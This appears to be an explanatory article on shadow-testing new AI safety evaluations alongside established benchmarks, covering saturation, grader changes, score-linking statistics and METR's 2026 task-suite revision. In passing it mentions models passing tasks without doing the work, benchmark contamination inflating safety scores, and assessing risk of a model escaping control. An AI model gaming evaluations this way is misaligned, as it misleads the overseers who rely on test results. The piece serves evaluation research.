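# Shadow testing of new AI safety evaluations before they replace established benchmarks

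## Why safety tests are replaced and what shadow testing is

A safety evaluation tests whether an AI system behaves harmfully or has a dangerous capability. AI companies run these tests before releasing a model and publish many of the results, which outside researchers use to compare models. A test can stop being useful when models become too capable for it, its questions leak, or someone finds mistakes in it. Before deciding whether to replace it, evaluators can use shadow testing, which means running the new test alongside the old one without publishing or acting on the new test's results.

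A simple safety test might measure whether a chatbot helps with violence. Each item is a prompt, such as a request for advice on hurting a neighbour without leaving evidence. The model writes a response, and a grader marks it safe or unsafe. The grader may be a person, a program that looks for certain phrases or a second AI model. Software called the harness presents the prompts, gives the model any tools it needs and records the results. If the grader marks 980 of 1,000 responses safe, the model scores 98%. A benchmark is a fixed set of items with a scoring rule. The construct is the property its designers want to measure, here the model's tendency to help with violence. A company may also set a release threshold, such as 95%, below which it must delay the release or add safeguards.

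Most safety benchmarks are scored in roughly this way. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 of them in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 79% relied mainly or only on pass-or-fail proportions. They also describe the score as a proxy of a proxy, because designers first turn the property they want to measure into prompts and then turn the responses into a number. The 98% therefore depends on the test's prompts, grader and harness as much as on the model.

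### Reasons for replacing a test

Often the old test has become too easy. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, define this state, saturation, by two conditions: evaluators can no longer tell the top models apart statistically, and the scores sit near the highest that the benchmark seems to allow. Their index uses the best score s₁ and the fifth-best score s₅, both as proportions:

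R = (s₁ − s₅) / √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / m]

saturation index = exp(−R²)

R is the gap between the two models divided by its standard error, so the index approaches 1 as the gap shrinks relative to that error. m is an effective number of items, set to the square root of the real number so that very large benchmarks don't dominate. With 1,000 items and scores of 98% and 96%, m is about 32, R is 0.47 and the index is 0.80, which is classed as high. By this measure, 29 of the 60 language-model benchmarks studied had high or very high saturation.

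The square root matters a good deal, because with m at the full 1,000 the same two scores give an index of 0.001, and the benchmark counts as hardly saturated. When the study tested that change, only 18% of benchmarks stayed in the same category, although their ranking changed little. The figure of 29 is therefore less certain than the ranking. The sample mostly covers knowledge, reasoning and coding, with no special focus on safety, but safety tests saturate too. OpenAI wrote in its system card for GPT-5 (the safety document that accompanies a model) that its standard test for disallowed content had become "relatively saturated", and it built a harder one.

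A near-perfect safety score may mean that a model has stopped giving harmful answers, or that its training data contained test items or answers, a problem called contamination. Amin Karbasi, chief AI scientist at Cisco, suggested in the July 2026 Axios news report *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that if every model scores 95%, the companies may be training on the benchmark. Test developers can keep the items private to try to prevent this. Akhtar and colleagues found private benchmarks no less saturated than public ones, but they examined only four private ones.

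Some tests were faulty from the start. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues, 2025) cites an audit of MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of general knowledge, that found errors in 57% of the virology questions it examined and in about 6.5% of questions overall. The paper recommends correcting labels or removing leaked items when the problem affects only part of a benchmark, and retiring the benchmark when its basic assumptions no longer hold.

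Changes to the grader are easier to miss, because the prompts stay the same. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) applied eight automated graders to the same responses from two older open models under an automated attack. Of 520 responses from one model, Llama-3, the HarmBench classifier counted 1.9% as harmful and OpenAI's moderation tool counted 7.7%. The HarmBench classifier missed fake news and fake reviews, while the moderation tool flagged about 30 refusals, mostly because they mentioned bombs or weapons. Llama-3 looked safer than the other model under HarmBench but less safe under the moderation tool, though the HarmBench difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The cutoff for harm also affects the result. With one grader that scored harm from 1 to 5, counting scores of 3 or higher gave a rate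 of 4.6%, and counting only 5s gave 1.3%. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a study of AI graders on a Chinese safety benchmark, reports that the grading template and the policy for disputed answers also affect scores.

The harness can change a score in the same way. In September 2026, OpenAI revised the figures for HealthBench, its test of health advice, in the system card for GPT-6 Astra because the earlier runs were misconfigured.

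A test can also become outdated while every part of it is intact, because the meaning of the concept it measures has changed. Language and social conventions change, which San Joaquin and colleagues call semantic drift. Developers also change their views on good behaviour. OpenAI, for example, has moved from refusal training towards what it calls safe-completions, where the safety of the content matters more than whether the model refused. A grader that counts refusals would mark a harmless partial answer as a failure.

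### What a change of test hides

Suppose a company's model A scored 98% on the old test last year. This year the company changes the test, and its new model B scores 80%. The 18-point fall could come from the model or from the test, and nobody can tell which without a third number, A's score on the new test:

A on old − B on new = (A on old − A on new) + (A on new − B on new)

Model A took both tests, so the difference between its two scores is the effect of changing the test. Comparing A with B on the new test then gives the effect of changing the model.

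| Model A on the new test | Fall due to the test | Fall due to the model | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 1 point | 17 points | B is much less safe than A |
| 80% | 18 points | 0 points | The test is harder and the models are alike |
| 70% | 28 points | −10 points | B is safer than A, although the published score fell |

A reader who sees only 98% and 80% cannot tell which of these rows applies. A company whose release threshold is 95% has the same problem. It might hold back a model that is safer than the last one, or lower the threshold to suit the new test and release a model that is less safe. If the company has already withdrawn model A, the missing number can no longer be measured.

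In this example, Model A is an anchor model, which evaluators run on both tests so that they can relate the scores. Converting scores from one test to the other requires more anchor models and some statistics, because the new test may be 18 points harder for A but only 5 points harder for B. In that case, no single correction fits both models, and the two tests may not measure the same thing.

### The four steps

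Shadow testing gathers the missing numbers while the old test, the incumbent, is still in official use. Evaluators first build the new test, the candidate, by writing the items, choosing the grader and setting up the harness. They then freeze all of it. Yu and colleagues recommend recording the exact system prompts, grader versions and scoring rubrics, since even small changes in a prompt may alter safety judgments. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) also call for version-locked evaluation.

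The evaluators then run both tests on the same models. They have to check that the versions match, because a company can update a model without changing its name. OpenAI warns in its GPT-5.6 system card that its comparison figures for earlier models come from their latest versions and may differ slightly from the figures it published at launch. San Joaquin and colleagues consider benchmarks fairly easy to replace, since evaluators can immediately apply a new one to the models already tested with the old one. That is true of a list of prompts but looks doubtful for the most demanding tests. Some outside testers told Axios that they now get days rather than weeks with a model before release, and one had been asked for a harder version of a cybersecurity benchmark that would require buying unpublished software flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each.

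The new test is then compared with the established one to find out whether it measures what it should and how the two sets of scores relate. Averages are not enough to show whether it measures the right thing, so people have to read the responses on which the tests disagree. This can be manageable. In the experiment by Wan and colleagues, all eight graders agreed on 928 of 1,040 responses, and the 112 disputed ones contained 39 of the 48 that a human reader judged harmful. The human reader was a single author, so those labels are one of several possible reference points. *Who Judges the Judges?* also points out that a review that concentrates on disagreements can miss errors that all the graders share.

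In the last step, the evaluators switch to the new test, revise it or keep the established benchmark, following a rule they wrote down before they saw the results. They write the rule early because someone who already knows the scores can nearly always find a respectable argument for the more flattering test. San Joaquin and colleagues observe that AI companies have little incentive to drop a benchmark on which their models look good, and that a change disrupts leaderboards and undercuts earlier claims.

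An overlap run is any period or experiment in which evaluators run both the established test and the candidate, whether or not they publish the results. Shadow testing is the stricter form, in which the candidate's results stay unpublished and affect no decision. This keeps a faulty candidate from misleading anyone, but it also reduces outside scrutiny.

### Where the term comes from

The term "shadow testing" comes from software engineering, where it is also called shadow deployment. Microsoft's *Shadow Testing* describes a procedure in which the current system keeps serving users while a candidate system receives a copy of the same traffic. Engineers compare the two systems' answers, but users receive only the current system's. Amazon Web Services' *Shadow tests* describes the same arrangement for machine-learning models.

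Shadow testing has known limits in the field it comes from. Engineers interviewed for *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022) treated it as one of several checks before a full release. It does not work for products that depend on users' reactions, such as recommender systems, because users never see the recommendations being tested.

When evaluators shadow test a safety evaluation, they use models to check the test itself. Diffy, a comparison tool that began at Twitter, is based on the premise that a new version of software is sound if it returns similar responses to the old one across enough varied requests. Similarity is a poor goal for a safety test, because a candidate that matched a saturated existing test on every model would separate the models no better, and there would be no point in adopting it. Where the two tests disagree, evaluators need evidence from outside both, such as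 expert readings of the responses, to decide which is right. Shadow testing also has a limitation here similar to the one with recommenders. Developers cannot train towards the candidate while its results stay hidden, so evaluators learn little from a shadow run about how well the test will work once developers do.

The word "shadow" has other uses in AI research. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) proposes testing an AI application in a "shadow phase", during which it runs beside ordinary office work without affecting the outcome. The "shadow evaluations" in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) test AI agents on research from unpublished papers.

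### How developers retire tests now

There is little sign of a standard procedure for updating safety benchmarks. For *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five benchmark developers, four in industry and one in academia, for about an hour each between November 2025 and January 2026. All five knew that benchmarks decay, but only one regularly updated his. He assumed that a prompt stops being valid once he shares it, and gave each dataset an estimated expiry date. The other four had not updated their benchmarks since publication and did not plan to. They mentioned the cost, the difficulty of getting new data and, in one case, not knowing whether anyone used the benchmark.

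Li and colleagues conclude that the field lacks established norms for when and how to retire, revise or supplement a benchmark. They contrast this with software libraries, which have version numbers and deprecation notices. They base their conclusion on their reading of the literature and on interviews. The interviews cannot show how common any practice is, because they covered only five people, recruited through professional networks and social media.

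The participants from industry said that they relied on internal evaluations, which drew on user logs and attempts to provoke bad behaviour, rather than on published benchmarks. One described these internal tests as constantly adapting. Some companies may therefore routinely run new tests beside old ones without publishing the results, but public AI documents rarely describe such trials, and the accounts they do give are usually partial. For example, OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra has an appendix, added after the original results, with the model's results on updated versions of some alignment evaluations. Because the public record in AI is so limited, four of the eight cases that follow come from unemployment statistics, school testing, car emissions and chemical safety, where overlap runs have a longer history and better records.

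## Linking old and new scores and deciding whether to switch

After an overlap run, evaluators have scores for some models on both tests. They can use these to convert old scores to the new test's scale, so that last year's scores and thresholds stay usable, and to judge whether the new test should replace the old one. Most of the conversion methods come from school testing, where researchers have worked on the problem for about a century.

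### Collecting scores that can be linked

The most direct way to link old and new scores is to give both tests to the same models. *WorkBench Revisited* (2026), which updates a benchmark that tests AI agents on workplace tasks, did this with one model. GPT-4 scored 49% on the original version and 57% on the corrected one, although the corrections affected at most about 14% of the tasks. Another model might have gained more or less than eight points, depending on how many of the corrected tasks it had been failing unfairly.

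People who take two tests in a row may be tired by the second, or better practised. *An NCME Instructional Module on Traditional Equating Methodology* (Kolen, 1988) describes the usual remedy of giving half the group the tests in the opposite order. A chatbot that starts every conversation afresh has neither problem, so giving the same test-takers both tests suits AI well. Moses points out another advantage of this design in *Scaling, Equating, and Linking* (2025), a handbook chapter on educational testing: evaluators can calculate the correlation between the tests directly.

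In another design, different models take the two tests, but some items appear in both. In Kolen's example, one group of students averages 72 on a 100-item test, and a second group averages 77 on a different 100-item test. On the 20 shared items, the first group gets 65% right and the second 75%. The second group therefore looks 10 points stronger but scored only 5 points higher, which suggests that its test was about 5 points harder. Kolen warns that this considerably simplifies the statistics and that a full analysis might even reverse the conclusion.

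Shared items could help a company that has withdrawn its old models but kept their answers to each item. The shared set has to resemble the whole test. If the test covers violence and fraud equally but most shared items concern violence, a model that has improved only on violence will seem to have improved more than it has. Moses reports a long-standing recommendation of at least 20 shared items, or 20% of the test. With AI models, the shared items are also the oldest and the most likely to have leaked into training data. Newer models would then score too high on them, and the candidate test would look harder than it is.

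When only the grader changes, evaluators can rescore the same responses. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) tested this with AI models that grade student essays. Replacing Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Sonnet 4.6 as the grader would have falsely lowered scores by 133 points, about three-quarters of a standard deviation of the human scores. Scoring 100 essays with both versions and correcting for the difference removed this error on average. Twenty essays were enough to detect four of the five grader changes with a probability of at least 86%, but detecting the smallest change, 19 points, required about 100 essays.

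The third design splits one population at random and gives each half a different test. Because the split is random, the difference between the two averages estimates the difference in difficulty. This design needs larger samples than giving everyone both tests, because the halves also differ by chance. It works well with thousands of pupils or households but is wasteful with a few dozen AI models. The way a special trial is run may also affect its results, which complicated the 1994 change in the US unemployment figures.

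### Converting a score

The simplest conversion subtracts the average difference between the tests, which works if the candidate is harder by the same amount for every model. Linear linking lets the difference vary:

y = mean(new) + [SD(new) / SD(old)] × [x − mean(old)]

Here x is a score on the old test and y is its equivalent on the new one. The means and standard deviations (SD, a measure of spread) come from the anchor models. A score one SD above the mean on the old test becomes a score one SD above the mean on the new test.

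Suppose a company has five anchor models and an old release threshold of 96%:

| Anchor model | Old test | New test | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 60% | 30 points |
| 2 | 93% | 68% | 25 points |
| 3 | 95% | 74% | 21 points |
| 4 | 97% | 80% | 17 points |
| 5 | 99% | 84% | 15 points |

The old scores have a mean of 94.8 and a standard deviation of 3.49, and the new ones have a mean of 73.2 and a standard deviation of 9.55. The slope is 9.55/3.49, so the old threshold of 96% becomes 73.2 + (9.55/3.49) × (96 − 94.8), or about 76.5%.

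A regression line looks similar, but its slope is also multiplied by the correlation between the tests. Regression is better for predicting one model's new score, because a model that did unusually well on one test probably had some luck and will tend to score closer to the average on the other. This pull towards the average makes regression a poor conversion rule. If the correlation in this example were 0.8, regression would turn an old score of 90 into 62.7, and regression in the other direction would turn 62.7 into 91.7. It would also move a strict threshold towards the average, making it easier to pass. Linear linking gives the same conversion in both directions. Moses traces the preference for it to the early 1920s, when psychologists were building on the US Army's intelligence tests from the First World War. In the table the correlation is 0.998, so the two lines almost coincide.

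Refitting the line without one of the models shows how much the result depends on that model. Without model 5, the slope is 2.86 and the new threshold is about 76.9%. Leaving out each model in turn gives thresholds between 76.2% and 76.9%, so the result is fairly stable, partly because the old threshold of 96% lies near the middle of the anchor models' old scores. An old threshold of 80% would become 32.7% with all five models and 31.2% without model 5, but neither figure is very reliable because no anchor model scored below 90% on the old benchmark.

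Sampling error matters more here. If we treat the items as a random sample of those the test could have used, a score p on n items has a standard error of about √[p(1 − p)/n], which is about 1 point for a score of 95% on 500 items. With a slope of 2.73, an error of 1 point on the old test becomes 2.7 points on the new one. If both tests have 500 items, the sampling errors in all ten scores give the converted threshold a standard error of roughly 1.3 points. Real data would also scatter more around the line than the data in this table, where every model lies within a point of it. Yu and colleagues found that safety benchmarks typically report scores without confidence intervals, so readers often cannot make this calculation.

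The choice of scale can move the threshold further. A rise from 98% to 99% halves the number of failures, while a rise from 50% to 51% hardly changes it. Statisticians therefore often replace percentages with log-odds, ln[p/(1 − p)], which spread out scores near 100%. Linking the same five models on log-odds gives a threshold of 74.3%, more than 2 points below the first answer.

*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) found the same dependence on scale in real scores. For six models with results on both MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro, the slope relating the two scores was 0.98 on log-odds, which is close to a constant shift in difficulty, but 1.31 on raw percentages. Evaluators should therefore choose the scale before they know which one gives the more convenient threshold.

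Equipercentile linking matches scores by rank instead of fitting a straight line. If half the test-takers score below 20 on one test and half score below 17 on the other, then 20 and 17 count as equivalent. These are roughly the figures in Kolen's example, which used two forms of a 40-question mathematics test and more than 3,000 students. The method can follow a curved relationship between the tests, but it needs many test-takers. With five models, it does little more than draw straight lines between neighboring points. The old threshold of 96 is halfway between the scores of models 3 and 4 on the old test, so the new threshold becomes 77%.

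These three methods give 74.3%, 76.5% and 77%, and none of them is wrong. Researchers still disagree about which equating techniques work best in which conditions, so Cambridge Assessment's *The biggest equating study in the world ever* compared 69 of them using data from 1,000 real examinations.

### Working from individual items

Item response theory uses the result on each item instead of the total score. In its common two-parameter form, the chance that a model passes an item is:

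P(pass) = 1 / (1 + exp[−a(θ − b)])

θ is the model's ability, which on a safety test means its tendency to respond safely. b is the item's difficulty, and a is its discrimination, or how sharply it separates models. When θ equals b, the model has a 50% chance of passing. When θ is one unit higher, the chance is 73% if a is 1 and 88% if a is 2.

A program estimates all these numbers together from the record of which models passed which items. If the two tests share enough models or items, it can put both on one scale. Evaluators then find the ability at which a model would be expected to score 96% on the old test, and add up its chances of passing each item on the new test to predict its score there. This works even when models have answered different sets of items. The method assumes that all the answers depend on a single ability, and it is less reliable for models outside the range used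 to fit it. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026), which uses a simpler version of the theory to build reusable sets of anchor items, warns of this second limitation for future models.

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 items and up to 192 models. This is a large sample for an AI study, but item response theory is usually applied to thousands of human test-takers. To check how stable the estimates were, the researchers split the models into two halves. The 25 AdvBench items that discriminated best in one half kept only 28% of their estimated discrimination in the other. Adding a statistical constraint that pulls extreme estimates towards ordinary values raised this to 68%. The estimates needed this constraint even in a study with up to 192 models, so an overlap run with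 ten can't support new estimates for hundreds of items.

An evaluator can use a well-fitted statistical model to choose test items that suit each AI model. On three of the benchmarks, about ten items chosen this way estimated the full score with 18–34% less error than ten random items, and cost 97–99% less than running the full benchmark. An evaluator could use a short test like this to keep an old benchmark going after a switch.

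Item-level results are often unavailable, and Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore fitted a similar curve to whole benchmarks:

score = 1 / (1 + exp[−α(C − D)])

C is a model's capability, D is a benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. The researchers used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 capability benchmarks, only about a fifth of the possible pairs. Two models that never took the same benchmark can still be compared if other models connect them, which is why they dropped any model with three or fewer results. The scale has no natural zero, so they set zero at the difficulty of the WinoGrande benchmark.

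On benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the fitted curves explained about 71% of the variation on average (mean R² = 0.71). The errors follow a pattern. Claude models do better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images, so a single capability number misses some differences between models. The fit also probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because most models score near zero on them, where the curve is flat. The difficulty of a saturated safety test is similarly hard to estimate, because its scores sit at the flat top of the curve.

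### When linking fails

Saturation of the old test is the most obvious problem. Suppose the five anchor models had scored 98.6%, 98.8%, 99.0%, 99.2% and 99.4% on the old test, with the same new scores as before. The slope would be about 30, so passing one more of the old test's 500 items would raise a model's converted score by 6 points, even though the old scores would differ by little more than chance. The formula would still produce a threshold, but it would be mostly noise, and readers couldn't tell that from the number alone.

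The old and new benchmarks should start running together while the old one can still separate models. *JP-TL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of translation between Japanese and English, compares new systems with a frozen panel of 20 weak and strong models, partly to avoid crowding at the top of the scale. Adding weaker models would also help a saturated safety test, but only in the lower part of the scale. A release threshold of 99% would still fall where the old scores barely distinguish models.

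The slope linking old and new scores is uncertain when there are too few anchor models. Costa examined two real benchmark links, based on seven and six systems, and calculated that with so few systems, only departures of about 25% or more from a slope of 1 could be reliably detected. Detecting a 10% departure would take roughly 23 to 31 systems with the same noise and spread of scores. Choosing systems that cover the whole score range could change that number considerably. Costa recommends doing this and including models from several families.

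Five versions of one company's model provide less evidence about how the old and new scores are related than five unrelated models, since they may share training data and refusal patterns. Evaluators can check whether the relationship differs between groups of models by fitting the line separately for each group, as school testers do with groups of students. Moses reports that the conversion between the ACT and the SAT, the two main US college admission tests, differs for men and women, largely because mathematics made up 25% of the total ACT score and 50% of the total SAT score. A conversion based on one developer's models could likewise be wrong for another's. Moses adds that some of the most serious problems in practice came from estimating a link in one group and applying it to others.

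A larger panel won't help if the tests measure different constructs. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues looked for common factors behind the eight safety benchmarks and found that one factor explained 47% of the variation between models and three explained 77%. They named the three refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both reward refusing harmful requests, correlated at 0.89. Both correlated negatively (−0.67 to −0.77) with OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful. Refusal strictness and truthfulness were almost uncorrelated (0.01).

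The benchmarks' names were a poor guide to these groups. Do-Not-Answer, a set of requests that models should refuse, was grouped with the truthfulness benchmark rather than with HarmBench. AdvBench, another refusal test, was grouped with a health benchmark. AdvBench and the health benchmark are the only two of the eight graded by checking responses for set phrases, so the third factor may partly reflect the grading method. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say that they can't clearly decide between two factors and three.

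High correlation is often offered as evidence that one test can stand in for another. Moses describes a recommended minimum of 0.866 for publishing a conversion table between different tests. At that level, knowing one score halves the uncertainty about the other:

reduction in uncertainty = 1 − √(1 − r²)

HarmBench and SORRY-Bench meet this standard, with a 54% reduction in uncertainty. But the standard only tests whether one score predicts the other, which is weaker than showing that the two benchmarks are interchangeable. A correlation of −0.77 reduces the uncertainty by about a third even though the two benchmarks reward opposite behaviour. Correlation also ignores the level of the scores. In the five-model example it is 0.998, yet a company that kept its threshold of 96% would fail every model on the new test. Correlation can also hide rare failures. If 10 of the candidate's 500 items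 concern biological weapons, a model that fails all of them loses only 2 points, which would barely affect a correlation across dozens of models.

Reversals in rank are more revealing because no order-preserving conversion from old scores to new ones can reproduce them. Suppose the old grader mainly penalises a hostile tone, while the new one mainly penalises dangerous detail. The old grader prefers a polite answer with dangerous instructions to a rude but harmless one, and the new grader prefers the rude one. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) proves this more generally under a simple model of grading, showing that if two versions of a grader differ in the relative weight they give to the criteria, every order-preserving conversion misranks some pair of answers.

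Educational testers reserve the word "equating" for links that make two tests interchangeable. Moses lists six requirements for it, including the same construct, the same testing conditions and equally high reliability. A new safety evaluation worth adopting will usually violate at least one of them by design, because evaluators want it to be more reliable than the established benchmark or to measure the construct better. Evaluators can therefore usually expect, at most, an approximate conversion that holds for a particular group of models.

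Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target*, propose a test for when a benchmark changes version. Its maintainers should run the same anchor models on both versions, using matching tasks where possible, and check for rank reversals and effects specific to one model. If the models' scores shift by roughly the same amount and the rankings hold, the maintainers can publish the two versions as a linked series, together with the evidence. Otherwise, they should report the results as separate series.

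That is sensible advice, but an equal shift is a strict condition when the scores are percentages. The scores of the five models above fall by between 15 and 30 points, yet a straight line still converts them almost perfectly. It would be better to require that one conversion rule fit all the anchor models to within their sampling error. Zhu and colleagues wrote mainly about AI agents and say that applying their argument to safety evaluations needs further study.

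### A decision rule written in advance

The rule for deciding whether to switch has to assess the new evaluation's quality separately from how well its scores can be linked to the old benchmark's. A good new evaluation may be impossible to link to a bad benchmark, and that alone is no reason to reject the new one.

The main quality criterion should be agreement with expert readers, who mark a sample of responses without knowing how either test scored them. The sample should include some responses on which the tests agree. Evaluators cannot treat the incumbent's scores as the correct answers, a problem regulators also faced when they replaced animal tests for skin allergy. The rule can also require the candidate to give nearly the same score when evaluators repeat it on the same model, and to distinguish between the best current models. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues recommend checking whether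 a new benchmark measures anything that existing ones don't.

*Benchmark Factory* (2026), a system that builds coding benchmarks automatically, already uses acceptance tests of this kind. Models' pass rates on a candidate benchmark must fall within a set band, and the candidate must rank certain models in the expected order. One deliberately poor candidate, made up of code changes of one to five lines, failed both checks. Models' pass rates on it were 91–95%, and no two models differed by more than three tasks.

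A builder who can revise a benchmark and try again gets several chances to pass such a check by luck. In simulations with up to five attempts, where the models had no real order to find, lowering the margin of the ordering check to 0.03 let through 3.3–4.9% of candidates. The stricter margin of 0.05, however, could reject a good benchmark on a small sample. The decision rule should therefore set both the pass mark and a limit on the number of attempts.

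An ordering check is harder to design for safety, because the expected order may simply come from the old test. Evaluators could instead use pairs of models that they already know differ in safety, such as one model before and after safety training, or an ordinary model and a copy deliberately trained to comply with harmful requests. If the new test's scores don't distinguish the models in such a pair, the test has a serious fault, even if its scores correlate well with the old test's.

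The possible results and decisions can then go into a short table:

| Candidate passes the quality criteria | Scores can be linked | Decision | Release threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Switch | Convert the old threshold and state its uncertainty |
| Yes | No, and the old construct no longer matters | Switch and start a new series | Set a new threshold from evidence about harm |
| Yes | No, and both constructs matter | Keep both | Give each test its own threshold |
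| No | Either | Reject, or revise and repeat the run | Keep the old threshold |

Converting a threshold keeps it about as strict as before for the anchor models, but does not justify that level of strictness. If nobody can explain why the old threshold was 96%, the converted threshold of 76.5% is no better justified, and the change of test is a good time to find a justification.

Keeping both tests adds work and can also block more safe models. If each test wrongly fails 5% of safe models, the errors are independent, and a release requires passing both, almost 10% of safe models will be blocked. Averaging the two scores avoids this but hides the trade-off that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found, since a model can raise its average by refusing everything when most of the tests are refusal tests.

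Readers can use version numbers to see which scores are comparable. In *JP-TL-Bench*, scores remain comparable after a small "patch" version, which may correct errors in the data. A major version introduces a new pool of anchor models, and its scores are not directly comparable with earlier ones.

The established benchmark should govern release decisions until a date or a named release fixed in advance. Otherwise, a company could pick whichever test each new model happened to pass. If a model passes the established benchmark but gives working instructions for a weapon during the new evaluation, ignoring that response because the test is only a trial would be indefensible. The rule can require staff to handle such a response like any other safety report, whatever the model's overall score on the new evaluation. But a good result on the new evaluation should never clear a model that failed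 the established benchmark.

A company still has to decide how much evidence to require before switching. If it switches too early, it may trust a faulty test, which could pass a dangerous model or hold back a safe one, and it breaks the series of results, perhaps for no benefit. If it waits too long, it keeps relying on a test that nearly every model passes, while the anchor models are withdrawn and the new test's items have more time to leak.

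A simple calculation makes the trade-off explicit. Let p be the probability that the candidate is sound, E the cost of adopting a faulty candidate, and D the cost of spending another test cycle on the incumbent when the candidate is sound. Switching has the lower expected cost when:

p > E / (E + D)

If a mistaken switch would do three times as much harm (E) as a needless delay (D), the company should be more than 75% confident before it switches. If the two harms are equal, anything over 50% is enough. Nobody can measure E and D precisely, but writing down a rough ratio forces the company to decide which mistake is worse. D rises as the old test saturates, which lowers the confidence needed. A company can reduce E by continuing to run a short version of the old test after the switch, because it can then reverse a mistake without leaving a gap in the old scores.

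## METR's change of task suite in January 2026

In January 2026, METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models, revised the set of tasks in its best-known test and moved to a new harness. Either change could affect a model's score. METR could separate the two effects, at least roughly, because it ran a few models on both sets of tasks in both harnesses.

### The 50% time horizon

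The test measures capability rather than harmful behaviour. An AI agent (a model equipped with tools) attempts tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and software scores each attempt as a pass or a fail. METR also estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, usually by paying professionals to do it and averaging the times of their successful attempts. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that this length is the time a skilled person needs, not the time the model spends working. When a model with a two-hour horizon completes a two-hour task, it is usually several times faster than a person.

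To find the horizon, METR fits a curve to each model's results, which can be written as:

P(success) = 1 / [1 + (t/h)^β]

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%. If h is 60 minutes and β is 1, the model has an 80% chance on a 15-minute task and a 20% chance on a four-hour task. If β is 2, those chances become 94% and 6%.

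The curve has the same shape as in item response theory, but METR sets each task's difficulty in advance from the time humans take to complete it. Human time is only a partly accurate measure of difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on METR's tasks and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

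The horizon also averages over very uneven results. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes on the original tasks. Among tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

Time horizons matter for safety because a model that can complete long tasks unaided could do more damage if someone misused it or if it escaped its developer's control. METR tends to prioritize measurements that help assess such risks. It also does broader risk assessments. For example, before OpenAI released GPT-5, METR evaluated whether the model posed a risk of catastrophic loss of control, according to its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025).

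The growth rate also matters because it affects how long companies have to prepare safeguards. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes Anthropic's plan to have specific security and monitoring measures in place by the time AI lets it make two years of progress in one. That threshold isn't a time horizon, but when METR investigated Anthropic's pace of research in 2026, one of its main pieces of evidence was that the line through the company's test scores had become about twice as steep, which can also happen when the test changes.

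### What METR changed

METR calls the two versions of the test Time Horizon 1.0 and 1.1.

| | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of 8 hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Long tasks with measured human times | 6 | 5 |
| Harness | Vivaria | Inspect |
| Models with estimates | 33 | 14 |

METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and altered 53. It made most of the removals and alterations because the task had a confusing description or scoring errors, or because a model could easily pass it without doing the work. All the new tasks came from HCAST, a collection that had already supplied many of the original tasks. The new tasks were not in the suite's first version but later passed METR's quality checks.

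If none of the altered tasks were among those removed, 102 tasks, less than half of the new suite, carried over unchanged. METR revised its estimate of how long a person would need for 26 of the altered tasks. Such a revision can change a model's time horizon even when the model passes and fails the same tasks as before.

The main benefit was greater precision for the strongest models. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the confidence interval was 4.4 times the estimated horizon of 289 minutes under version 1.0, but only 2.3 times the estimate under version 1.1. But METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 long tasks and relied on estimates for the other 26. METR later found that about 80% of such estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length, so a task estimated at eight hours could easily take three.

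METR also replaced Vivaria, the harness it had built itself in 2023, with the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect, because Inspect is open-source and widely used.

### Separating the tasks from the harness

METR first ran the old tasks in both harnesses with five models. The table gives their horizons in minutes.

| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | −35% |
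| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | +5% |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | −17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 | +34% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 | −7% |

The changes go in both directions and largely cancel out, leaving an average fall of about 6%. To see whether they were more than chance, METR used a paired t-test on each model's task scores:

t = mean(d) / [SD(d) / √n]

For each task, d is the model's success rate in Vivaria minus its success rate in Inspect, and n is the number of tasks. Because the test compares the two success rates on the same task, differences in difficulty between tasks cancel out. A large t means the average difference is large relative to its standard error.

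Two models, GPT-4o and o3, scored significantly higher in Vivaria. METR concluded that they were somewhat sensitive to the scaffold (the prompts and tools around the model) and that Vivaria's happened to suit them slightly better. The 34% rise in Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon came without a significant difference in its task scores, so a horizon can change that much with little evidence that the model did better.

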